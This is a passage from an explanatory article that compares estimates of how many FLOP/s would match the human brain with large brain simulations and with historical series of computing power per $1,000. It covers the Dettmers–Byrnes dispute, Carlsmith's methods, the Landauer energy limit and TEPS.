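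The difference is largest for Purkinje cells, the most complex neurons in the cerebellum. Dettmers gave them about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites with ten branches each. Pairing every synapse with every branch takes a billion operations, while processing each synapse and each branch once takes 110,000.

Byrnes had a similar objection to how the formula handles time. The formula pairs each of five recent moments at a synapse with each of five at a branch, which multiplies the amount of computation by 25. A program could instead keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it at each step. He also pointed out that most synapses have received no spike in the previous few hundred milliseconds, so a program could skip them most of the time.

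Together, these changes lower the estimate by a factor of about 50,000, from 10^21 to 2 × 10^16, which is very close to Kurzweil's figure. Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate. He was arguing only that 10^21 was wrong, and he considered the true figure an open question. In December 2025 he wrote that he had become more confident in this part of his argument.

His objections are convincing as far as the arithmetic goes. But Dettmers calculated the computation needed for one way of imitating a neuron, and his figure isn't a lower bound if another way gets the same result with less. The deep network achieved such a saving when it imitated a pyramidal neuron 2,000 times faster than solving the neuron's equations.

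They don't settle whether the biology that Dettmers left out matters. Byrnes answered that building something that works like a brain is much easier than understanding everything in one. A cell may need thousands of proteins to carry out a step that a computer can do with a few instructions, so copying the biology in detail could take far more computing power than running the brain's algorithm. Kurzweil had made a similar point in 2005, noting that the equations for a single transistor are complicated but a few formulas can describe a circuit of transistors that multiplies two numbers. Byrnes admitted that he had not proved his point and that the disagreement came down to differing intuitions.

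Dettmers had anticipated the idea that better algorithms could do the brain's job with less computing, and called it "rather arrogant". He argued that neurons need a lot of energy, so evolution should have removed any waste. He accepted that AI doesn't need to copy every detail, but asked which details it could leave out.

That question is fair, and it applies to Kurzweil's thousand calculations per event as much as to anyone else's number. The argument from evolution is weaker because evolution was saving energy in living tissue, which is different from saving arithmetic on a chip. Diffusing chemicals can combine thousands of signals while using almost no extra energy from the cell, but a computer has to calculate the result. Copying such a process exactly could therefore take a great deal of computation, even if the brain is extremely efficient.

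### Networks with as many neurons as a brain

Since 2024, several groups have run simulations with about as many neurons as the human brain or its cortex. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons at Fudan University in Shanghai. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one with the same number of neurons and twice as many synapses, run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team from the Jülich research centre in Germany scaled a network up to the size of the cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer.

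Other groups have simulated fewer neurons in more realistic detail. Feng and colleagues cite a model of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer that reproduces the electrical behaviour of individual cells much more closely. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one human hemisphere that has far fewer neurons than a real hemisphere but about 12,000 synapses per neuron.

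| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips |
| Human brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million cores |
| Human cortex, JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Thousands of graphics chips |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
| Human hemisphere | 3.5 million | 42 billion | 768 cores |

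The Fudan simulation ran much slower than a brain. Lu and colleagues needed 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The smaller hemisphere model was about as slow. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), ten seconds of activity took around 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine. If all the cores were working, that's about 16 minutes, or more than 90 times slower than real time. Feng and colleagues report that the computation on LineShine took roughly 2,900 seconds, but they don't say how much brain activity it covered.

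In the Fudan timings, the firing rate also affected running time much less than the counting formula implies. Under the formula, raising the rate from 7 to 30 more than quadruples the computation, but the running time less than doubled. A straight line through those two results suggests that each simulated second would take about 49 seconds to run even if no neuron fired.

Wang and Aimone, of Sandia National Laboratories, noted that the Fudan network had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine, which performs 10^18 FLOP/s. They concluded that today's largest computers are "in the ballpark" of what's needed to model every synapse. Such computers may still run slower than a brain. The Fudan simulation took 65 seconds for each second of brain activity, and a machine with 10^17 FLOP/s could perform 6.5 × 10^18 operations in that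 time.

The formula gives a much lower figure for the same network. At 7 spikes a second, the network's 47.8 trillion synapses produce 3.3 × 10^14 events per simulated second. With ten operations per event and ten per neuron update, and each neuron updated every millisecond, the total is about 4 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. The machine could perform more than a thousand times that many operations in 65 seconds.

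Most of the gap comes from moving data. LineShine's nodes have a combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but Feng and colleagues sustained 2.4 × 10^16, or about 1 percent of that peak. Spikes travel between nodes in small messages, averaging 357 bytes, while the machine's network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. When a spike arrives, the neurons it affects are scattered across memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The whole-brain model also needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory.

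A computer's advertised FLOP/s are therefore misleading for anyone planning to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. At 1 percent efficiency, a machine with a peak speed of 10^16 FLOP/s does only 10^14 useful operations a second. But other ways of building intelligent machines wouldn't necessarily be as inefficient. Most AI models consist of large, regular blocks of arithmetic that graphics chips handle far more efficiently.

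### What the simulations leave out

The Fudan and LineShine networks have as many neurons as a brain, but both use a simple kind that adds up its inputs and fires, which Beniaguev's study needed only one unit to reproduce. Neither network includes learning. Lu and colleagues gave neurons up to 1,000 synapses on average, although they acknowledged that real neurons can have as many as 10,000.

Brain scans show roughly how strongly regions are connected, and the programs fill in individual connections at random to match, so the wiring isn't a copy of any person's either. Feng and colleagues save memory by regenerating synapses from random numbers whenever a neuron fires, which works only because the synapses never change. Researchers do have a detailed wiring diagram for the fruit fly, but its brain has only about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

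Lu and colleagues compared their network with scans of one of the researchers. At rest, the simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.93, but the team had tuned the network to match those signals, so this mainly shows that the tuning worked. They also tested it on a task in which the researcher rated how pleasant pictures were. Instead of the pictures, the team fed the network signals worked out from the activity of the researcher's own visual cortex. The network's activity then predicted the ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.575.

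Dettmers argued in 2015 that simulations of this kind are weak evidence of progress in AI, because they reproduce patterns of activity without recognising objects or forming memories. That criticism still holds for the human-scale networks. They show that a computer can simulate as many neurons as a brain has, but not that simple neurons are enough to do what a brain does.

Simulating more realistic neurons would take much more computing power. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 9 million neurons, or about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron. LineShine used about 280,000 per neuron, almost 3,000 times less. The comparison is rough because the two simulations may have run at different speeds relative to a living brain. At the mouse model's rate, 86 billion neurons would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than three times Kurzweil's unrounded upper bound. Wang and Aimone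 expect that adding dendrites and learning could eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses.

Engineers have also built neuromorphic computers, whose circuits borrow features of the brain. Many keep memory close to the processing circuits and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, which avoids some of the waiting that slows ordinary supercomputers. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a system with specialised hardware that ran a standard model of a patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time, though the model has only about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses.

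Larger machines still fall well short of a human brain. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth of the lower estimate for the brain's synapses. Lu and colleagues doubted that a hardware shortage was the only obstacle to using such machines for a whole human brain. The brain's long-range connections are very uneven, so any machine that divides them among thousands of chips must still carry a great many signals between chips.

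## How wide the range of brain estimates is, and what other measures say

Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10^14 operations per second, Kurzweil at 10^16 and Dettmers at 10^21. In his 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith compared the methods behind such estimates and judged how much weight each method deserved.

### What Carlsmith set out to estimate

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He assumed the computer already had the right software, and enough memory and internal bandwidth to keep its processors busy.

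Joseph Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the brain, not the smallest amount that would work or an amount "equivalent" to the brain. He explained the difference in a summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, by imagining builders who want a brick bridge but can study only a steel one. They may become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the steel's job, but they still won't know how few would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

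Urban's milestone series counts a computer that performs 10^16 calculations per second as exactly one brain. Carlsmith's question is compatible with Muehlhauser's point that a more efficient design could need much less computing power.

Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He warned that they were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower figures. Many told him that views on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition a scientist trained in.

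### Four methods and their results

Besides the mechanistic and functional methods, Carlsmith considered a limit based on the brain's energy supply and, more briefly, comparisons based on how much information the brain moves around.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Neurons, synapses and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
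| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | 20 watts of power | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | Up to 10^14 |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

He gave the mechanistic method the most weight. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Multiplying these gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Allowing each of 10^11 neurons between 100 and a million operations a second to determine whether it fires gives the same range.

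Carlsmith also allowed for learning, which the brain-scale simulations leave out. Simple learning rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side, using perhaps three to five operations per update. Other changes are too rare to add much computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appear or disappear over two weeks. He concluded that learning would probably fit within 10^17 FLOP/s as well, though he considered it a major source of uncertainty.

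The ends of this range are judgements. Carlsmith started with one operation per spike at a synapse and added a margin of two orders of magnitude. He also counted operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one operation per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

In Kurzweil's example, a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors. The brain may likewise need many synaptic events for one useful operation. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, although he noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

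The estimates from image classifiers depend even more on guesswork. Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, at 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guessed how much larger the network would need to be to match people fully, and what share of the visual cortex classifies images. With a tenfold increase and a tenth of the visual cortex, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. With a thousandfold increase and 1 percent of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, it is 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. He said he had basically pulled the thousandfold figure "out of thin air". He also doubted that the share was meaningful, and compared it to the fraction of a horse's legs that a wheelbarrow automates.

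Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Both figures express his personal confidence and are not calculated probabilities. His conclusion implies that Urban's 10^16, being larger than 10^15, would also more likely than not be enough. But it allows for an almost 50 percent chance that more than 10^15 is needed, and his upper figure is a million times larger.

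### The limit set by the brain's energy use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases some heat. The minimum for one bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain runs at about 310 kelvins on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

- 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit
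- 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = about 7 × 10^21 bits a second

The brain therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases one bit, that is also the most FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the brain's power supply. Adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases 8 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. An efficient digital multiplier for 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, including intermediate results, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

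Dettmers's figure of 10^21 is slightly above the maximum for 8-bit arithmetic. To perform that many ordinary 8-bit operations, the brain would have to waste no energy.

The brain may not work by ordinary arithmetic, which erases information. A reversible operation keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it erases nothing, and in theory a computer can do almost any calculation with such operations. Two physicists Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, still expected the brain to erase a lot of information. Riedel pointed out that deciding which way to dodge a flying rock means reducing the light from trillions of photons to a single choice. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought some of the brain's processes might be nearly reversible.

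The brain's energy use is stronger evidence. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. Twenty watts is enough for the brain to use about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP, its main fuel, each second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do work as useful as one FLOP, which would put the computing power needed to match the brain below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

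This argument doesn't need Landauer's principle, as Carlsmith acknowledged, so it avoids disputes about the principle. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes critics who argue that the principle merely follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and others who claim that quantum entanglement can violate it. The argument's weak point is the number of ATP molecules per useful operation, which is an expert's judgement.

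### Why published estimates differ so much

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a range of 10^13.5 (roughly 3 × 10^13) to 10^25 FLOP/s for the brain. The top is about 300 billion times the bottom. At the hardware prices on the page, a machine with the brain's computing power would cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion. By July 2019, the group's *Brain performance in FLOPS* gave a wider range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

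These are ranges of published estimates. AI Impacts did not check every estimate, and it noted that some "do not appear superficially credible". Much of the spread comes from authors answering different questions, as the following estimates show.

| What the computer has to do | FLOP/s | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's basic abilities | Under 10^15 | Drexler |
| Simulate a network of spiking neurons | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
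| Simulate electrical activity in detail | 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Simulate the chemistry inside cells | 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Simulate the brain's molecules in real time | 4 × 10^29 | Henry Markram |

Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates come from their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's internal workings as well as its abilities. The estimates cover the levels of detail that workshop participants considered most plausible. Markram, a neuroscientist who builds brain simulations, gave his figure in a 2018 video.

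Moravec's 10^14 is an estimate of the computing power efficient programs would need to do the brain's jobs. The 10^25 figure is for simulating cell chemistry, and such a simulation must follow every reaction it includes, even one that only keeps the cell alive. Because the two figures are for different tasks, it would be a mistake to average them or treat them as the low and high ends of one measurement.

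The two questions are related, though, because nobody has settled the dispute between Dettmers and Byrnes over how much biological detail a program can leave out. This is why Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 even though they are all answers to the same question.

### Counting messages instead of operations

Operations per second don't measure how fast a computer moves data, which limited the LineShine simulation. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. Engineers developed this measure for supercomputers. In the test, the machine builds a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges, then searches outwards from a chosen point. Its score is the number of links it follows each second. Because the network is random, the next piece of data could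 be almost anywhere in memory.

A brain can't take the test, but it is already a network, and a spike crossing a synapse is something like a computer following a link. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives this calculation:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes a second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The best computer on the test in 2014 was Sequoia, an American supercomputer, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. This is slightly above the low estimate for the brain and about 1/28 of the high estimate.

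AI Impacts argued that communication may be the brain's limiting factor. It estimated that the brain uses at least 10 percent of its energy to send signals along nerve fibres, and that these fibres make up much of the brain's mass. The brain would probably have evolved to use this energy and mass for something else if that had been more useful than faster communication.

The comparison assumes that one spike does about as much as following one link. It also ignores communication inside neurons and differences between the brain's network and the test networks. The largest test networks had about 2 × 10^12 points with 32 links each on average, while the brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with thousands of connections. AI Impacts expected these network differences to matter little, since the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of links.

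The TEPS calculation multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate, just as mechanistic estimates of computation do, so an error in either number throws both methods off by the same factor. This makes TEPS less independent as a check on those estimates than the group implied when it called TEPS relatively independent. The main advantage of TEPS is that it doesn't require guessing how many operations each spike requires.

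Converting the brain's TEPS to FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain balances calculation and communication as supercomputers do. Eight supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and applying this ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But engineers chose that balance for supercomputers, and the brain may have evolved a different one.

Comparing the brain with a single chip gives a much lower estimate. Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. Nvidia's V100 graphics chip moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. If the chip communicates 10 to 300 times faster than the brain, perhaps it also calculates at least as fast, which would put the brain at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. This is at least a hundred times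 lower than the previous estimate, although both methods are meant to measure communication. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and gave them little weight.

### How much the brain stores

The V100 looks much weaker when the comparison includes memory. Ten of these chips have a combined speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough. But each holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes, so storing one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them. That many chips would have a combined speed of at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, hundreds of times Carlsmith's figure.

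Estimates of the brain's memory also vary widely. Moravec assumed one byte per synapse and estimated 10^8 megabytes, or 10^14 bytes. Kurzweil estimated both what a person knows and the physical state of the brain's connections. For the first, he supposed that an expert has learned about 100,000 chunks of knowledge in one field, or about 1 percent of everything the person knows. At a million bits per chunk, the total is 10^13 bits, or a little over one terabyte (10^12 bytes). For the second, he multiplied 10^14 connections by 10,000 bits each to get 10^18 bits, or about 125,000 terabytes. This is 100,000 times the first figure because it includes details of the connections that may not correspond to anything the person knows.

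Other estimates fall between Kurzweil's two. AI Impacts put the brain's memory at 10 to 100 terabytes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound of about 60 terabytes, based on 10^14 synapses with about 5 bits each. But the measurement Carlsmith used, about 4.7 bits per synapse, was a minimum, so the true capacity could be higher.

The same paper discusses Zheng and Meister's calculation that people process only about 10 bits a second when they speak, type, memorise digits or solve a Rubik's cube, while the light-sensitive cones in one eye take in more than 10^9 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a person would process about 2.5 × 10^10 bits in 80 years, or roughly 3 gigabytes, which is tens of thousands of times less than Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory. This total leaves out innate skills and instincts, and anything people learn but don't use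 in these tasks, so it can't replace an estimate of storage.

The kind of memory also matters, because disks are far too slow for a program that has to use its stored connections many times a second. AI Impacts calculated that enough disk storage for its estimate of 10 to 100 terabytes cost $300 to $3,000 in 2015, so by this measure a $1,000 computer could already have been at human level.

The amount of fast memory in supercomputers has grown more slowly than their calculating speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer. El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many FLOP/s but has only 540 times as much memory. Its memory of 5.4 × 10^15 bytes is 54 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and less than a twentieth of Kurzweil's higher estimate. A milestone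 series based on memory would therefore have risen much more slowly than one based on operations.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates have not narrowed the range much. Zanichelli and colleagues called the hardware needs of brain emulation "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. They quoted Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s without narrowing it. They also showed that a program can reduce the computation by about a factor of a hundred if it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond.

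Several other recent figures are close to Carlsmith's, partly because they are based on his. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15 directly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from 10^15 and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The result is 10^24 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^16 a second, give or take a factor of 100. Neither figure is independent evidence for Carlsmith's estimate.

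*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, the same figure as Urban, and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. It cites Sandberg and Bostrom for that range, although their estimates for the three levels of detail the workshop favoured start at 10^18. The paper treats 10^16 as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates a higher range, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron update and 1,000 to 2,000 updates a second, the fastest that neurons can fire. A second calculation, based on 7.5 million terabytes of storage, gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. These figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, while Zanichelli and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic for their own calculations, so the FLOP/s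 figures in the two works are not directly comparable.

*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* looks for computation at a much smaller scale, treating proteins and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, as computing units. With 10^11 brain cells and at least 10^7 units in each, the brain would perform at least 10^18 operations a second even if each unit performed only one. This estimate holds only if the activity of these molecules counts as computing, and much of it may simply keep the cells alive.

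*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites a still higher estimate, in which quantum effects in protein fibres could give each neuron 10^13 operations a second, or 8.6 × 10^23 across 86 billion neurons. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would need at least 2,500 watts under Landauer's principle, more than a hundred times the power it actually uses. The proposal could be right only if nearly all of these operations were reversible, and there is no good evidence that they are.

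Experiments on small animals are a more promising way to narrow the range. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith proposed simulating a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans* well enough to reproduce its behaviour, then testing how far the simulation could be simplified. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar programme for worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish. Very few datasets so far record both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain.

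## Measuring how much computing $1,000 buys

Computing power is easier to measure for machines than for the brain because computers have prices and published speeds. Dividing speed by price for machines from different years gives a series of data points. For example, a workstation that runs a million instructions a second and costs $10,000 provides 10^5 instructions a second for $1,000. But researchers choose different machines, prices and measures of speed, which together can change the result for a single year by a factor of a hundred.

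### Machines and prices

A series may follow the best buy of each year, a wide sample of machines, or the average of what people bought. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post with an updated version of Kurzweil's chart, describes each dot as "the frontier of computational price performance of the day". Moravec plotted better and worse buys together, and the gap between them narrowed in the 1990s, probably because competition drove out the weaker machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates an average by dividing the total speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. In late 2025 the best buy among these chips gave about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average purchase.

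Part of that gap comes from how Epoch AI prices the chips. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google builds them mainly for its own use.

The price can also cover a whole computer or only its processor. In late 2005, an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell desktop that contained it cost $809 (Nordhaus 2007, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*). Pricing the chip alone makes $1,000 appear to buy 3.7 times as much computing. For leading data-centre hardware, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-chip server by eight, so its price per chip includes the surrounding equipment.

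Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, converted purchase prices into a cost per second of use. He assumed 10 percent interest after inflation, 10 percent depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, plus running costs. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* put the price of renting cloud computing in 2015 at around a hundred times that of other forms of computing.

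Kurzweil's 2024 chart ends with two of Google's AI chips, which customers could rent but not buy, so he had to work out an equivalent price. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly estimates a price of $4,730 for one Google chip, using hourly rates and other sources.

Inflation matters less than these choices. Epoch AI's measure grew 49 percent a year after adjusting for inflation and 45 percent without the adjustment. Over ten years, those rates would produce increases of 54-fold and 41-fold.

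### What counts as one calculation

No single speed test suits every machine since 1900, because many early ones could only add. Nordhaus therefore linked several measures, beginning with addition times and ending with SPEC, a set of timed programs that includes chess, word processing and physics simulations. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one. This person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. A one-MIPS computer scores about 150 million on this scale, so Nordhaus's "computations per second" are much smaller units than Kurzweil's.

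Errors could have built up along this chain of tests, so the economist Ray Fair ran a direct check on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. The computer took 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications and 315 seconds to do a trillion additions. Using a formula of Moravec's, these times imply a speed 4.7 × 10^11 times that of hand calculation, close to the 4.1 × 10^11 obtained from the chain of tests. The check covered only simple arithmetic.

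Modern benchmarks agree less closely on how fast price-performance has grown. When Nordhaus applied two of them to the same 30 computers from 1998 and 1999, one showed price-performance improving by 46 percent a year and the other by 27 percent. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose about 490-fold by his own measure, but only 180-fold on a test based on ordinary PC tasks.

How much computing $1,000 buys also depends on the unit. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of Kurzweil's latest book, calls a calculation "a pretty slippery item". On an old mainframe, moving a number might take one clock tick and adding two numbers might take six. By Nordhaus's rough conversions, the fastest personal computer in his 2006 list performed about 17 billion instructions a second, but only 5 billion FLOP/s.

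Kurzweil's 2005 book also measures computing in transistor cycles, where one cycle is one transistor switching once. The cost per cycle was halving every 1.1 years, while the MIPS rating of a processor was doubling every 1.8 years. The second figure leaves out falling processor prices, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Kurzweil considered the cost per transistor cycle a more accurate measure of price-performance, but it could overstate progress, because extra transistors help only if the chip's design uses them.

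The number of operations per second that $1,000 buys on an AI chip can change by a factor of ten depending on numerical precision. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits specialised for AI, is roughly ten times as fast as traditional 32-bit arithmetic. The LessWrong post lists Nvidia's H100 chip at 6.5 × 10^13 operations a second for $1,000 with 16-bit numbers and 1.3 × 10^14 with 8-bit numbers.

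Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations on graphics chips (GPUs). This keeps its series consistent but leaves out the gains from lower precision that AI developers now rely on. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. A chip that performs 10^15 16-bit operations a second scores 1.6 × 10^16, and so does one that performs 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. On this measure, moving from traditional 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores is a fivefold gain, although operations per second increase tenfold.

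Most chip ratings are peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications, but real programs run slower. The LineShine brain simulation, for example, ran at 1 percent of its machine's peak. The SPEC benchmarks avoid this problem by timing real programs, but their results depend on whether the machine runs one task or many at once. Since about 2005, much of the improvement in processors has come from adding cores, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them.

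In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the economists Coyle and Hampton used SPEC's floating-point tests to measure processor speed on single tasks and on many tasks at once. After 2015, the cost of a given amount of work fell about 9 percent a year when processors could run many tasks at once, but the cost of a given speed on a single task rose about 15 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that goes beyond FLOP/s to include memory and communication between chips.

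### The series of Moravec, Nordhaus and Kurzweil

| Series | Machines | Measure of speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | About 150 computers since 1900 | MIPS | Per $1,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 253 devices since the 19th century | Linked benchmarks | Cost per second of use, in 2006 dollars |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 49 famous machines | Instructions per second | Per $1,000, adjusted for inflation |
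| Kurzweil, 2024 | Machines from more than 80 years | FLOP/s, estimated from MIPS before 1970 | Per dollar, in 2023 dollars |

The series are not fully independent. Kurzweil's 2005 chart shares some machines with Moravec's, and Nordhaus used Moravec's formula for some of his machines. All the series show that computing has become enormously cheaper, but some show a steadier fall in price than others.

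Growth accelerates in Kurzweil's 2005 chart much as it does in Moravec's, with the doubling time falling from three years at the start of the 20th century to two in the middle and one at the end.

Nordhaus found a less regular pattern. The cost of computing barely changed before the 1940s, then fell quickly. Progress slowed to about 24 percent a year between 1975 and 1985, before the fastest decade in his data. The programmer's review similarly describes Kurzweil's 2024 chart as flat from 1978 to 1988. Urban's series therefore begins near the end of a slow period, just before an exceptionally fast one.

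### The milestones checked against machines

The table compares the speeds implied by Urban's series with the nearest available evidence, counting an instruction, a calculation and a floating-point operation as equal. The 1990 value is halfway between the 1985 and 1995 milestones on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | Implied by the series | Evidence | Actual speed for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10^4 | Sun-3 workstation, 1 MIPS for about $10,000 | 10^5 |
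| 1990 | 3 × 10^5 | Low-end personal computer, 1 MIPS for $1,000 | 10^6 |
| 1995 | 10^7 | The 1990 computer, improved at Nordhaus's rate | About 4 × 10^7 |
| 2005 | 10^10 | Kurzweil's 2004 computer, 2,000 MIPS for $2,000 | 10^9 |
| 2015 | 10^13 | Cheap hardware in 2017 | 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 |

The 1985 milestone of 10^4 instructions a second for $1,000 is too low. Moravec rates the original Macintosh of 1984 at half a MIPS, or 5 × 10^5 instructions a second. At the milestone's rate, a Macintosh would have cost $50,000, many times what Apple charged. The milestone fits an older kind of machine, Digital's VAX, which gave research groups 1 MIPS for $100,000 in the early 1980s.

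The 1995 figure is calculated, so it is weaker evidence than a real machine with a known price. Moravec says that individual AI programs had 30 MIPS available by 1994, but he gives no price. A 30-MIPS computer would have matched the 1995 milestone at $3,000 and beaten it at any lower price. Both pieces of evidence suggest that the milestone was about right or somewhat too low.

By 2005 the milestone was too high. Kurzweil wrote that year that personal computers provided more than 10^9 calculations per second, which is a tenth of what the series requires. Nordhaus's comparison of two computers supports his figure. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer cost about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s, and a 2004 Dell personal computer was 34 times cheaper for the same speed, so the Dell provided about 1.1 × 10^9 FLOP/s for $1,000.

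More generous counting can close the gap. By Nordhaus's conversions, the Dell's speed is equivalent to about 3.6 × 10^9 instructions a second per $1,000. If its processor made up the same share of the price as in his 2005 example, counting only the processor's price would raise this to about 1.3 × 10^10. But Urban's series is about what a $1,000 computer can do, and a processor can't run without the rest of the machine.

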